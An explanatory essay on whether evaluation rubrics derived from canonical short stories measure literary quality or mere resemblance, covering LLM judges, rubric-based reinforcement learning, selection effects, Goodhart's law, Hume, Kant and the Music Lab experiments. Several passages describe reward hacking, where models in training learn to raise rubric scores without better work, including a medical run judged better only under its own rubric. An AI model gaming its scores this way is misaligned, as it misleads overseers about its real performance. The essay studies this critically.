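# Do evaluation rubrics learned from celebrated works reward imitation or quality?

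## How criteria are learned from celebrated works

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a program uses to score a piece of work. Teachers have long graded essays with rubrics. AI developers now rely on them too, to measure and improve what language models write, because most writing has no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many rubric-based systems and describes a rubric as breaking an overall judgement of quality into explicit items that an evaluator can check one at a time.

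Sometimes experts write a rubric's criteria directly, as when 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots built on 5,000 conversations. This is expensive, and experts often cannot put into words what they respond to, so a common shortcut is to start from work that people already admire. An exemplar is a work that someone holds up as a model of quality, and a canon is the set of works that a culture or field treats as its best. A learned rubric is a set of criteria that a person or program derives from such examples instead of setting in advance.

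Learning a rubric from celebrated works is appealing because studying good writing is a natural way to find out what good writing is. But people chose these works before anyone measured the writing, and luck, fashion and the habits of a few editors may have influenced their choices. The resulting rubric might measure quality, but it might also measure resemblance to what people have already celebrated.

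### A rubric from ten stories

Literary Hub's *the most anthologized short stories of all time* tallies the stories in 20 general-interest anthologies published between 1983 and 2017. Ten stories appear in five or more of them. Tim O'Brien's "The Things They Carried" has ten appearances. James Baldwin's "Sonny's Blues" and Jamaica Kincaid's "Girl" have eight each, Raymond Carver's "Cathedral" has seven, and Flannery O'Connor's "A Good Man Is Hard to Find" and Joyce Carol Oates's "Where Are You Going, Where Have You Been?" have six each. Donald Barthelme's "The School", Charlotte Perkins Gilman's "The Yellow Wallpaper", Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery" and Bharati Mukherjee's "The Management of Grief" have five each.

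The tally leaves out genre, theme and prize collections, and its compiler concedes that it skews American. It also skews toward the mid-to-late 20th century. Literary Hub dates nine of the ten stories in a separate feature on iconic stories, and eight of those are from between 1948 and 1990 (the exception is "The Yellow Wallpaper", from 1892). Any canon reflects the people who select it in this way. *Notes toward a mid-C20 Western short-story canon* (2025) applies the same counting method to an earlier batch of anthologies and finds about 70 stories that appeared in more than one of them. Its author describes the result as the canon "as seen by mid-20th-century white mainstream anthologists".

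Suppose a reader goes through the ten stories and writes down what most of them seem to share. The reader might end up with these four criteria, invented here for illustration:

1. Consequence: late events grow out of what the story has already shown.
2. Particular detail: the objects, speech and places belong to these characters and would not fit just any story.
3. Unexplained ending: the story stops without anyone stating what it meant.
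4. Plain prose: the sentences stay close to the everyday speech of their time.

Consequence and particular detail are plausibly part of what makes a story good in any period. Unexplained endings and plain prose look more like the taste of later twentieth-century American magazines and writing classes, since plenty of admired older fiction states its moral in ornate sentences. But leaving the ending unexplained may really make a story better, and the ten stories alone are not enough to tell.

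Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use criteria like these in *Rubric Curriculum RL* to train a model to write fiction. Their 13-item rubric includes "Show, Don't Tell" and "Thematic Subtlety", which is about whether the story avoids "moralizing conclusions". The last item, "Originality & Unresolved Mystery", is partly about whether the story leaves readers with "lingering curiosity".

Turning a rubric into a number takes one line of arithmetic. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use, each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$ and a verdict $c_j$, which is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

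$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With equal weights, a fable that has a tight plot and exact detail but ends on a stated moral in ornate prose meets two of the four criteria and scores 0.5. A story in plain prose with an open ending, but with arbitrary events and stock details, also scores 0.5. Doubling the weights on consequence and detail moves the fable to 0.67 and the second story to 0.33, which seems right. But the ten stories give no reason to prefer those weights over any others, because most of them meet all four criteria.

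### From a score to a trained model

A person can apply the four criteria to a few dozen stories. For thousands, developers use an LLM judge, a language model asked to score or compare pieces of work. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls this the default way of evaluating text at scale. It is cheap but has known faults. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists preferences for longer answers, whichever answer comes first (or last), the judge's own output, and answers with citations, even fabricated ones.

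A reward model also scores outputs, but without a written list of criteria. Developers train it to give these scores, then use them to train another model. An LLM judge with a rubric can provide scores for the same purpose.

Motwani and colleagues train a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight stories for one prompt, and a judge compares them in pairs. Each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, averaged over the current criteria. The program subtracts the group's mean reward, so better-than-average stories get a positive number and the rest a negative one. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the word choices in the positive stories slightly more probable and those in the negative stories slightly less so. After hundreds of rounds, the model writes in whatever way has won these comparisons.

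This training loop measures quality only through the score, so it reinforces whatever raises the score, even if the writing gets no better. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to raise the score without improving the work. A fault in the criteria therefore does more harm in training than in grading. A judge that overrates open endings misgrades some stories, but a model trained against that judge may learn to give every story an open ending.

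### Where the criteria come from

The reader with the ten anthologized stories is using the oldest method, reading admired work and listing what it shares. The anthology editors and the reader both decide what counts as good, the editors by choosing the stories and the reader by choosing which of their countless common features to write down. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) built a fiction rubric partly this way, combining narrative theory, the norms of workshops and editors, and their own reading of human and AI stories. Their exemplars are 1,388 stories by 431 authors, from 100 anthologies they bought, so a story counts as good in that data if an anthology editor accepted it.

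Ordinary stories share many of the features that celebrated works have in common, so a second method compares the exemplars with a contrast set of less celebrated works and keeps only the features that distinguish the two groups. A person or a program can make the comparison, and Chen and colleagues describe several systems that do it automatically with pairs of preferred and rejected model outputs. Whoever sorted the works decided what is good, but the choice of contrast set matters about as much as the choice of exemplars. Plain prose would probably drop out of the ten-story rubric if the contrast set were unpublished American stories from the 1970s, since the rejected writers also wrote plainly, but it might become the top criterion if the set were Victorian magazine fiction.

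Rajendhran and colleagues also compared AI stories with human ones, and derived penalties for stock phrases and predictable plots. These penalties are sensible, but they are criteria for telling human writing from AI writing, and a dull human story could avoid them all. The team added another penalty, for overwrought language, after models trained toward the rubric's positive criteria began to produce it.

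Language models can also write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model a question and a reference answer and had it produce 7 to 20 rubric items, each weighted by its label: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional", and 0.9 for a "Pitfall" to avoid. The reference answers stand in for expert judgement, so the criteria define a good answer by what the reference contains. Using references seems to help in medicine. Models trained on these rubrics scored 35.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench, compared with 32.0% for rubrics generated without a reference and 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

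Any good medical answer must include certain facts, but fiction mostly has no such requirement. A model given "The Lottery" as its reference could easily write a rubric item that requires a village setting or a late shock. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection more generally, arguing that many rubrics in effect describe an "ideal" answer in the style of the reference, which suits fields with strong norms but works poorly for open-ended writing.

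Experts' comments can replace the reference answer. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) start from the comments that reviewers leave in the margins of drafts. A language model infers a rubric from these comments, uses it to predict what a reviewer would write about other passages, and revises the criteria where its predictions don't match the reviewer's comments. Over nine tasks, the average match between predicted and reference comments rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.93 with the refined one. Only two of the tasks use comments from real reviews; the researchers built the rest from existing benchmarks. The rubric treats a passage as good if these reviewers would praise it or let it pass without complaint. Because it is inferred from comments, it omits any virtue that nobody mentions.

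A model can also take the expert's place. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 critique short stories by a much smaller model, then write a rubric from a sample of ten graded stories. They were open about using Opus as a substitute for human experts, which let them test a training method without paying people. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the model synthesizes its own reference answer, writes yes-or-no criteria from it, and trains on the result. In both cases, the criteria reflect a model's existing taste, and any human judgement in them comes from that model's earlier training.

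The last method skips written criteria and fits a reward model to recorded choices. In the usual sequence, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, developers first fine-tune a model on examples, then sample pairs of its answers and fit a reward model to people's preferences between them, and finally train the first model against the reward model's scores. A standard way to do the fitting assumes that the chance of people preferring $A$ to $B$ depends on the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

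$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The program adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The choices may be readers' votes, prize juries' decisions, an expert's preferences or, in science, citations. For instance, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the more cited of two papers from the same field and year as the better one, and calls citation counts a "community verdict".

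The people who decided what counts as good therefore vary a lot from one reward model to the next, and they need not agree. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) reports that individual researchers' taste can differ substantially from the judgement of the wider population. Reward models are also harder to inspect than rubrics. Anyone can read the four criteria above and object to plain prose being one of them. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes story reward models for returning a score or a preference without explaining why one story is better. Such a model could reward plain prose without anyone noticing until somebody tested for it.

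### Three questions

The ten-story rubric could fail at three different points, and evidence about one of them does little to settle the others.

The ten stories may be famous without being better than a hundred others that editors passed over. According to Literary Hub's own feature on iconic stories, a list of the best ones "would look quite different". Rereading the ten will not help much to determine whether fame tracks quality, because readers already know their reputation. A better test would be an experiment that keeps the works the same and varies how famous they are, or how famous people believe them to be.

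Even if all ten stories are superb, they could share habits that have nothing to do with their quality. A rubric that rewards those habits measures style conformity, meaning resemblance to the exemplars' surface style whether or not the work is good. The useful evidence on whether a learned rubric measures style or quality comes from cases where the two differ, such as skilled imitations that readers judge blind, and from large comparisons of prestigious with ordinary writing.

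Agreement with human ratings is weak evidence that AI evaluators avoid this error, since a judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons or share their faults. Consistent verdicts are also weak evidence. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found that those that gave the same verdict on a repeat run were often severely biased toward either the first or the second answer in a pair. The old bias toward long answers had nearly vanished. Finding such faults requires tests that change only one feature of a text, and training runs that show what a model produces when it is trained to maximize the score.

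AI evaluators may also have a bias that owes nothing to the canon. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. Perplexity measures how hard the model finds a text to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $n$ tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. An evaluator has a typicality bias if it prefers familiar, predictable text when quality is equal.

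Typicality bias can conflict with a bias toward the canon. Kincaid's "Girl" has hardly any plot and consists almost entirely of a mother's instructions to her daughter, joined by semicolons. An evaluator that rewards the style of canonical works would score a close imitation of "Girl" highly, but one with a typicality bias might well score a conventional story above both the imitation and "Girl" itself.

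## What a selected sample can and cannot teach

### Survivors only

Suppose 90% of famous stories leave their endings unexplained. This figure alone gives no reason to put unexplained endings in a rubric, because 90% of forgotten stories may have them too. What matters is how common the trait is among famous stories compared with all stories. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation:

$$\frac{P(\text{famous} \mid \text{trait})}{P(\text{famous})} = \frac{P(\text{trait} \mid \text{famous})}{P(\text{trait})}$$

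Suppose one story in a hundred becomes famous. If 90% of all stories have an unexplained ending, the right-hand side is 1, and these stories have the same 1% chance of fame as any other. If only 45% do, their chance doubles to 2%, and a story that explains its ending has a chance of about 0.2%. A reader who has only the famous stories cannot tell which case is true.

This is survivorship bias, the best-known selection effect (a pattern in a sample that comes from how its members got into it). *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) discusses it in business bestsellers such as *Good to Great*, which lists seven characteristics that 11 "great" companies shared, and points out that whoever writes such a book selects the traits as well as the companies. Traits can be selected from the ten anthologized stories in the same way. A reader who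 checked them for 200 yes-or-no traits, each present in half of all stories, would find about 11 that appear in at least eight of the ten by chance alone.

One-sided examples seem to sway people even when they know the examples are one-sided. Lifchits and colleagues showed some participants five college graduates who had founded startups, and showed others five dropouts who had co-founded the same companies. Participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to build a billion-dollar company. Of those who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples. All 1,317 people in the analysis had correctly answered questions about how one-sided the examples were.

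A sample of successes can be enough to show that a trait is more common among successful works if it represents successes fairly and the reader already knows how common the trait is in general. An editor who has read thousands of submissions may well know how common it is, which is a reason to trust an editor's criteria more than a list of what ten famous stories share.

### A model of fame

Comparing famous stories with ordinary ones deals with survivorship. It does not deal with the fact that stories become famous for reasons other than quality. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let a story's fame be

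$$F = Q + V$$

where $Q$ is its quality and $V$ is its visibility, meaning everything else that gets a story noticed, such as a well-connected publisher, a convenient length for the classroom, or luck. Assume that $Q$ and $V$ are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The culture celebrates the top 1% of stories by fame.

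Fame then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The top 1% of a normal distribution begins 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the cutoff at $F = 3.29$. The average within that tail is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the tail's probability:

$$\lambda = \frac{\phi(2.326)}{0.01} = 2.665$$

So celebrated stories average 2.665 standard deviations above the mean in fame, or $F = 3.77$. Quality and visibility enter the sum in the same way, so each contributes half, about 1.88.

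The average celebrated story is better than 97% of all stories. But celebrated stories are just as unusual in visibility as in quality, and only about 27% of the top 1% of stories by quality are also in the top 1% by fame.

Inside the celebrated set, quality and visibility stop being independent. To see this, let $D = Q - V$. $D$ is independent of $F$, so choosing stories by $F$ leaves its variance at 2. The variance of $F$ itself shrinks to $2[1 - \lambda(\lambda - 2.326)] = 0.194$, since all the celebrated stories sit in a narrow band above the cutoff. Because $Q = (F + D)/2$ and $V = (F - D)/2$, the correlation between them is

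$$\frac{\text{Var}(F) - \text{Var}(D)}{\text{Var}(F) + \text{Var}(D)} = \frac{0.194 - 2}{0.194 + 2} = -0.82$$

The less visible a story was, the more quality it needed to get in. Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's paradox. McElreath uses it to explain how newsworthy studies could look less trustworthy just because reviewers care about both newsworthiness and trustworthiness. In a short online simulation (rmcelreath, 2017), rigour and innovation correlate at +0.25 among 500 papers, and a journal accepts the 10% with the highest combined score. By the calculation above, the expected correlation among accepted papers is about −0.56.

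The even split between quality and visibility was only an assumption. If $w$ is quality's share of the variance in fame, the model becomes $F = \sqrt{w}\,Q + \sqrt{1-w}\,V$, and the same steps give these results for the top 1%:

| Quality's share of fame | Average quality | Average visibility | Correlation between them inside the celebrated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 2.53 | −0.66 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 1.88 | −0.82 |
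| 90% | 2.53 | 0.84 | −0.66 |
| 99% | 2.65 | 0.27 | −0.28 |

When quality accounts for 90% of fame, celebrated stories stand out three times as much for quality as for visibility, so a rubric that compares them with ordinary stories should be mostly sound. But among the celebrated stories, the correlation between quality and visibility is still −0.66, so comparing them with each other is still risky.

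### How the contrast set changes the rubric

Nobody can observe quality ($Q$) or visibility ($V$) directly in a text, so a rubric has to use features that correlate with them. Suppose exact detail correlates with quality at 0.5 and is uncorrelated with visibility, while brevity correlates with visibility at 0.5 (short stories fit more easily into anthologies) and is uncorrelated with quality.

If quality accounts for half of fame and the contrast set is random stories, celebrated stories score 0.94 standard deviations higher on both exact detail and brevity. A rubric that weights features by how well they distinguish the two groups will weight them equally. If quality accounts for 90% of fame, the gaps become 1.26 for detail and 0.42 for brevity, so brevity still gets a quarter of the total weight.

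Suppose someone asks readers to rate only the celebrated stories and looks for features that go with high ratings. Even if the readers judge quality perfectly, brevity will correlate with their ratings at −0.32, so the rubric will penalize it. The same method can penalize a feature that goes with good writing. If plain prose correlates with quality at 0.2 and with visibility at 0.6, perhaps because teachers find it easy to assign, its correlation with quality among the celebrated stories is −0.26.

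Under the model, a better contrast set would be forgotten stories that had the same visibility as the famous ones, because with $V$ equal, any remaining difference in fame comes from quality. In practice, this would mean matching each celebrated story with a forgotten one of similar length from the same magazine and year. Matching on reviews as well would remove much of what the rubric is supposed to find, because two stories with equally good reviews are probably of similar quality already.

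Machine-learning researchers study a related problem, called learning from positive and unlabelled data. Medical records, for instance, list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones they have missed. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey the methods and the assumptions behind them. Applied to stories, the celebrated ones carry the label "good" and the rest carry no label, which is different from being bad. For a story with features $x$,

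$$P(\text{celebrated} \mid x) = e(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x)$$

where $e(x)$ is the chance that a good story with those features becomes celebrated. If that chance is the same for every good story, a program can treat all uncelebrated stories as bad and still rank stories in the right order. The order also survives if the chance rises only with how clearly good a story is.

If a good work's chance of becoming celebrated depends on other features, such as its length, then ranking works by how likely they are to be celebrated may not rank them by how likely they are to be good. Suppose 30% of long stories are good and 1% of those become celebrated, while 20% of short stories are good and 3% of those become celebrated. Short stories are then twice as likely to be celebrated (0.6% against 0.3%) but less likely to be good. A program could correct for this using $e(x)$, the chance that a good work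 with features $x$ becomes celebrated, but nobody knows $e(x)$ for literature. The method also assumes that every work labelled as celebrated is good, which is probably false for most canons.

The choice of contrast set matters for AI training too. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 refine rubrics by finding what distinguished pairs of answers, then trained a small model on each version. With the original rubrics, the trained model beat a reference model on 31.3% of general prompts. Refining on one pair of good answers raised this to 33.5%, one pair of great answers to 36.8%, and four varied pairs of great answers to 39.7%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so part of the gain may be agreement with its own criteria. But scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, rose too, from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the four varied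 pairs.

Canonical stories have been selected for visibility as well as quality, and that selection produces the reversed signs. The answers that Zhang and colleagues used had not been selected for fame, so their result does not justify building rubrics by comparing canonical works with one another.

### When writers aim at the score

A rubric that wrongly credits brevity can still help pick out good stories. With an even split, a score that predicted fame perfectly would correlate with quality at 0.71, which would be useful to an editor with a thousand submissions. Problems start when writers, or models in training, aim for a high score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, distinguishes several ways this happens, some much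 worse than others.

Choosing very selectively from a fixed set of works is the mildest case. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error, which is the same as the fame model. If both parts are normally distributed, the measure becomes less informative at the top but does no harm. When quality and error vary equally, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 among all stories to 0.30 among the top 1%. Average quality still rises with stricter selection, from 1.88 in the top 1% to 2.38 in the top 0.1%. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this outcome "benign" and show that it also holds when goal and error are correlated, as long as both are normal and the goal varies more.

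Extreme errors can make a high score a poor guide to quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if quality has a ceiling and the error follows an exponential distribution, quality eventually stops rising however high the score goes. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of quality, score and quality can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. By their rough rule for such cases, safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995 between score and quality. Style might behave like this, because there is probably a limit to how coherent a plot can be, but a writer can always add another exact detail.

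All of these results are about choosing among existing works. When writers who know the rubric produce new ones, it matters why a feature went with quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Unexplained endings could work the same way. A skilled writer can leave the ending unexplained because the rest of the story has made its meaning clear, but a weak writer who deletes the last paragraph does not make the rest of the story any clearer.

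Suppose some writers try to match the rubric's style marks and others ignore them, so that the standard deviation of $V$ triples while $Q$ doesn't change. The correlation between score and quality then falls from 0.71 to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. If every writer matched the marks equally, the scores would be inflated but the ranking would stay the same.

Writing does get worse if the marks take time away from things the rubric leaves out. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimizing a measure that covers only some of the relevant features can, under certain assumptions, be arbitrarily bad. The four-criterion rubric from the ten stories omits humour, rhythm and whether the characters are interesting. It also has no penalties, and *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) finds that rubrics written in advance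 tend to emphasize what a good answer contains more than what it should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one medical training run in which judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

Zhang and colleagues work out which errors in a score do the most damage in training. In the standard setup, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each output $y$ by an exponential of its score:

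$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the score, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of outputs grows from 10% of what the model writes to 63%. Mistakes in ranking these outputs therefore matter far more than mistakes in ranking lower-scoring ones. In calculations by Zhang and colleagues, a score that ranked only the top 10% correctly came close to the ideal result, while one that was wrong only at the top eventually made performance collapse.

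This is a problem for rubrics that come from comparing famous stories with ordinary ones, because that comparison mostly shows how to tell good from mediocre. Most of the ten anthologized stories get full marks on the four-criterion rubric, so it can't separate better from worse among the high-scoring stories that training will push the model to write.

### Hume's defence of the canon

The classic argument for learning from celebrated works comes from the philosopher David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume grants that beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a property of objects. But he argues that some qualities are naturally suited to please people, and that critics discover them by experience. He treats the rules of composition as general observations about what has pleased "in all countries and in all ages".

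Individual readers often miss these qualities, because they hurry, lack practice or dislike the author. Hume therefore takes as the true standard of taste the "joint verdict" of a few "true judges", who combine good sense and delicate feeling with practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He also trusts lasting admiration, because authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable only for a while. His example is Homer, who had pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and still pleased Paris and London.

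The fame model makes this argument precise. Suppose a work's quality stays the same, but each age gives it an independent draw of visibility. Averaged over $k$ ages, the variance of visibility falls to $1/k$ of its single-age value, and quality's share of the variance in fame rises to $k/(k+1)$, which is 50% for one age and 90% for nine.

The weak point is the assumption that each age judges a work independently. Teachers assign what their own teachers assigned, and publishers reprint what schools order. If a work's visibility in any two ages correlates at 0.5, quality's share never rises above two-thirds, however many ages pass. Hume himself describes how one age could influence the next when he writes that every convert to the admiration of a real poet "is the cause of some new conversion". He is describing how good taste spreads, but admiration for a lucky work could spread the same way.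 The Music Lab experiments tested this possibility by letting separate audiences choose among the same songs. The anthology canon, which is mostly postwar, has also had little time to settle.

Hume thought that calling John Bunyan the equal of Joseph Addison was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now far more celebrated than Addison's work. Hume was a careful critic, but he mistook the taste of his circle for a permanent fact, and later readers corrected him, much as his theory predicts.

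Critics have long complained that Hume's argument is circular. If true judges need practice and comparison, and they get them from the great works, their praise of those works is not independent evidence. Hume argues that whether someone has good sense and no prejudice is a question of fact. He takes his test for delicacy from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho's kinsmen try wine from a barrel, and one tastes leather and the other iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. We could test an evaluator in a similar way by making a small, known change to a text and checking whether the evaluator detects it.

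*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* identifies two standards in Hume's essay, the general rules of art and the verdict of the judges. A written rubric resembles the rules, and a reward model fitted to experts' choices resembles the verdict. Hume seems to let the reader's pleasure overrule the rules. He says Ariosto pleases despite his incoherent stories, but that if the supposed faults themselves pleased readers, they would not be faults. He also wants the rules to be based partly on observing what pleases "when presented singly and in a high degree". A list of traits that famous stories share skips this step, because those stories always present their traits in combination.

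### Kant and the problem of copying

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant agrees that great works should serve as models but doubts that anyone can turn them into instructions. He defines genius as a talent for producing something "for which no definite rule can be given", so originality is its first requirement. Because there can be "original nonsense", a work of genius must also be exemplary, meaning that others can use it as a standard for judging. That standard cannot be "set down in a formula", so other artists have to gather it from the work and test their own talent against it, taking the work as a model "not for imitation, but for following".

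Kant admits that this difference is hard to explain. In his account, followers learn from a great work that they too can break free of the rules, and they create a new rule by doing so. Less gifted people form a school, which teaches rules collected from the master's works and their peculiarities. At worst they copy even the blemishes, which the master left in only because removing them would have weakened the work. A learned rubric closely resembles the rules of Kant's school, and one or two of the four criteria could easily reward blemishes.

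Rubrics still have a use in Kant's account. He insists that every fine art has a mechanical part that people can learn by rule, and he mocks writers who think they can prove their genius by ignoring all rules. He also says that if taste and genius conflict in a work, genius should give way. Criteria like consequence and exact detail could belong to the mechanical part. On this view, a rubric can identify incompetent stories but not great ones.

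The history of literature only partly supports Kant. Hume's examples of lasting fame include Virgil and Terence, who both worked closely from Greek models. If great writers can imitate that closely, originality can't require much distance from earlier works. Still, if Kant is right, a rubric derived from the works admired in 1900 should underrate many of the works that readers came to admire later. If it ranked them about as well as it ranks older works, the rubric would have captured more than Kant thinks a formula can.

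A narrower objection holds even if Kant is wrong about genius. Originality depends on what came before, so it is not a feature that original works have in common. None of the other nine stories is built from instructions as "Girl" is, so a reader listing what most of the ten share would leave that form out. If the rubric did reward that form, it would reward copies of "Girl".

If ten stories differ independently on many traits, their average is about a third closer to each story than the stories are to one another. A rubric that scored resemblance to the canon as a whole would therefore give its highest score to a blend of the ten rather than to any of the originals.

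One could make originality a criterion, as Motwani and colleagues did in their fiction rubric. This is reasonable, but it requires the judge to compare the story with everything else the judge knows, and a list of features was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary. A program could instead measure how much a story differs from earlier ones. That measure alone would reward what Kant called original nonsense, so the program would still need a separate measure of quality.

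### Separating imitation from quality

Some of these problems go away if researchers edit a text and compare the two versions, instead of comparing celebrated texts with others. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed criterion in two ways. In the first, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. This test alone is unfair to the edited answer, which may just have lost something it needed. In the second, the model writes the best answer it can while breaking the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. The criterion stays in the rubric only if, in both tests, an LLM judge prefers the answer that meets it.

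One example is a question about which of three numbers is prime, with a proposed criterion that the answer check the options in at least two steps. The criterion fails because splitting a good one-step answer into two steps doesn't improve it. It can look valuable if the only test is to cut both steps from a good answer, since that removes all the reasoning.

Across nine sets of questions, rubrics built with both tests picked the better answer 79.2% of the time. Accuracy was 76.1% with only the first test, 77.3% with only the second, and 71.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. Most of the improvement over the directly written rubrics came in reasoning and mathematics. On the RM-Bench chat questions, which are closer to open-ended writing, accuracy rose only from 63.0% to 68.0%.

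For fiction, the second test would involve removing the explanation from an excellent story that explains its ending, then judging whether the story improved. This is much better than checking whether famous stories explain their endings. But an LLM does the judging, and if it is biased toward canonical style, canonical criteria will pass the test. An edit can also damage a story simply because the rest was written to go with what the edit removed.

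A fuller test would score a rubric on stories from four groups, with typicality (resemblance to the exemplars) and quality varied separately. The scores below are invented, to show what three different rubrics would do:

| Stories | Rubric that measures only quality | Rubric that measures only style conformity | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and good | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Typical and bad | 2 | 8 | 5 |
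| Atypical and good | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Atypical and bad | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three rubrics give the same scores to the first and last groups. A test that compares prize-winning stories with clumsy amateur ones uses mostly these two groups, so a rubric that measures nothing but style can pass it perfectly. The two middle groups tell the rubrics apart. With $T$ and $A$ for typical and atypical, and $G$ and $B$ for good and bad, the average scores give two separate effects:

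$$\text{quality effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(TG - TB) + (AG - AB)\right]$$

$$\text{conformity effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(TG - AG) + (TB - AB)\right]$$

The quality rubric has effects of 6 and 0, the style rubric 0 and 6, and the mixture 3 and 3. Checking $TG - TB$ and $AG - AB$ separately is also useful, because a rubric might reward good writing only in a familiar style.

Finding the stories is the hard part. Skilled pastiche with arbitrary events could fill the typical but bad group. Good atypical stories could come from other literary traditions or from writers whom critics rediscovered late, as long as the readers rating them don't recognize them. Readers should rate the stories blind, because using fame to decide which ones are good would repeat the original problem. The readers should also come from several backgrounds, since they may otherwise have learned their taste from the same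 anthologies. About 63 stories in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

Typicality also needs two measurements, because a story can resemble the canon and still be hard for a language model to predict. If an LLM judge favours both canonical style and predictable text, but the canonical-looking stories in the test are less predictable than the others, the two biases could cancel out and the judge would appear to have neither. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure every story's perplexity and balance it across the four groups.

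## Experiments on fame, exposure and examples

### The same songs in separate markets

Nobody can tell from the ten anthologized stories how much of their fame is due to quality, because literary history happened only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this problem by running several copies of a small market. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it.

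The site randomly assigned each participant to one of nine "worlds". People in the independent world saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in the eight social worlds also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so only chance and people's influence on each other could make a song a hit in one social world and a failure in another.

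The researchers ran this design twice. In the first experiment, they arranged the songs at random in a grid. In the second, they listed the songs from most to least downloaded, which made popularity harder to ignore. Each social world had about 700 people and the independent one had about 1,400, according to Salganik and Watts (2009) in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

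The experiments measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent world. Songs that were better by this measure also did better on average in the social worlds. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Downloads were more unequal in every social world than in the independent one. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, where popularity was more visible.

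The worlds would have differed somewhat even if nobody had influenced anybody, because each had different people in it. To allow for this, the researchers split the independent world into random halves 1,000 times and measured how much each song's share differed between the halves. The differences between social worlds were larger.

Copying can turn luck into lasting fame. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its current share of downloads. In the long run, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one song ends up with at least three times as many downloads as the other. The shares also settle as downloads accumulate, because each new one changes them less. Someone who arrived late could therefore see one song hold a large lead for years. Because the songs are equally good, that lead is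 not evidence of quality, though Hume took lasting admiration to be such evidence.

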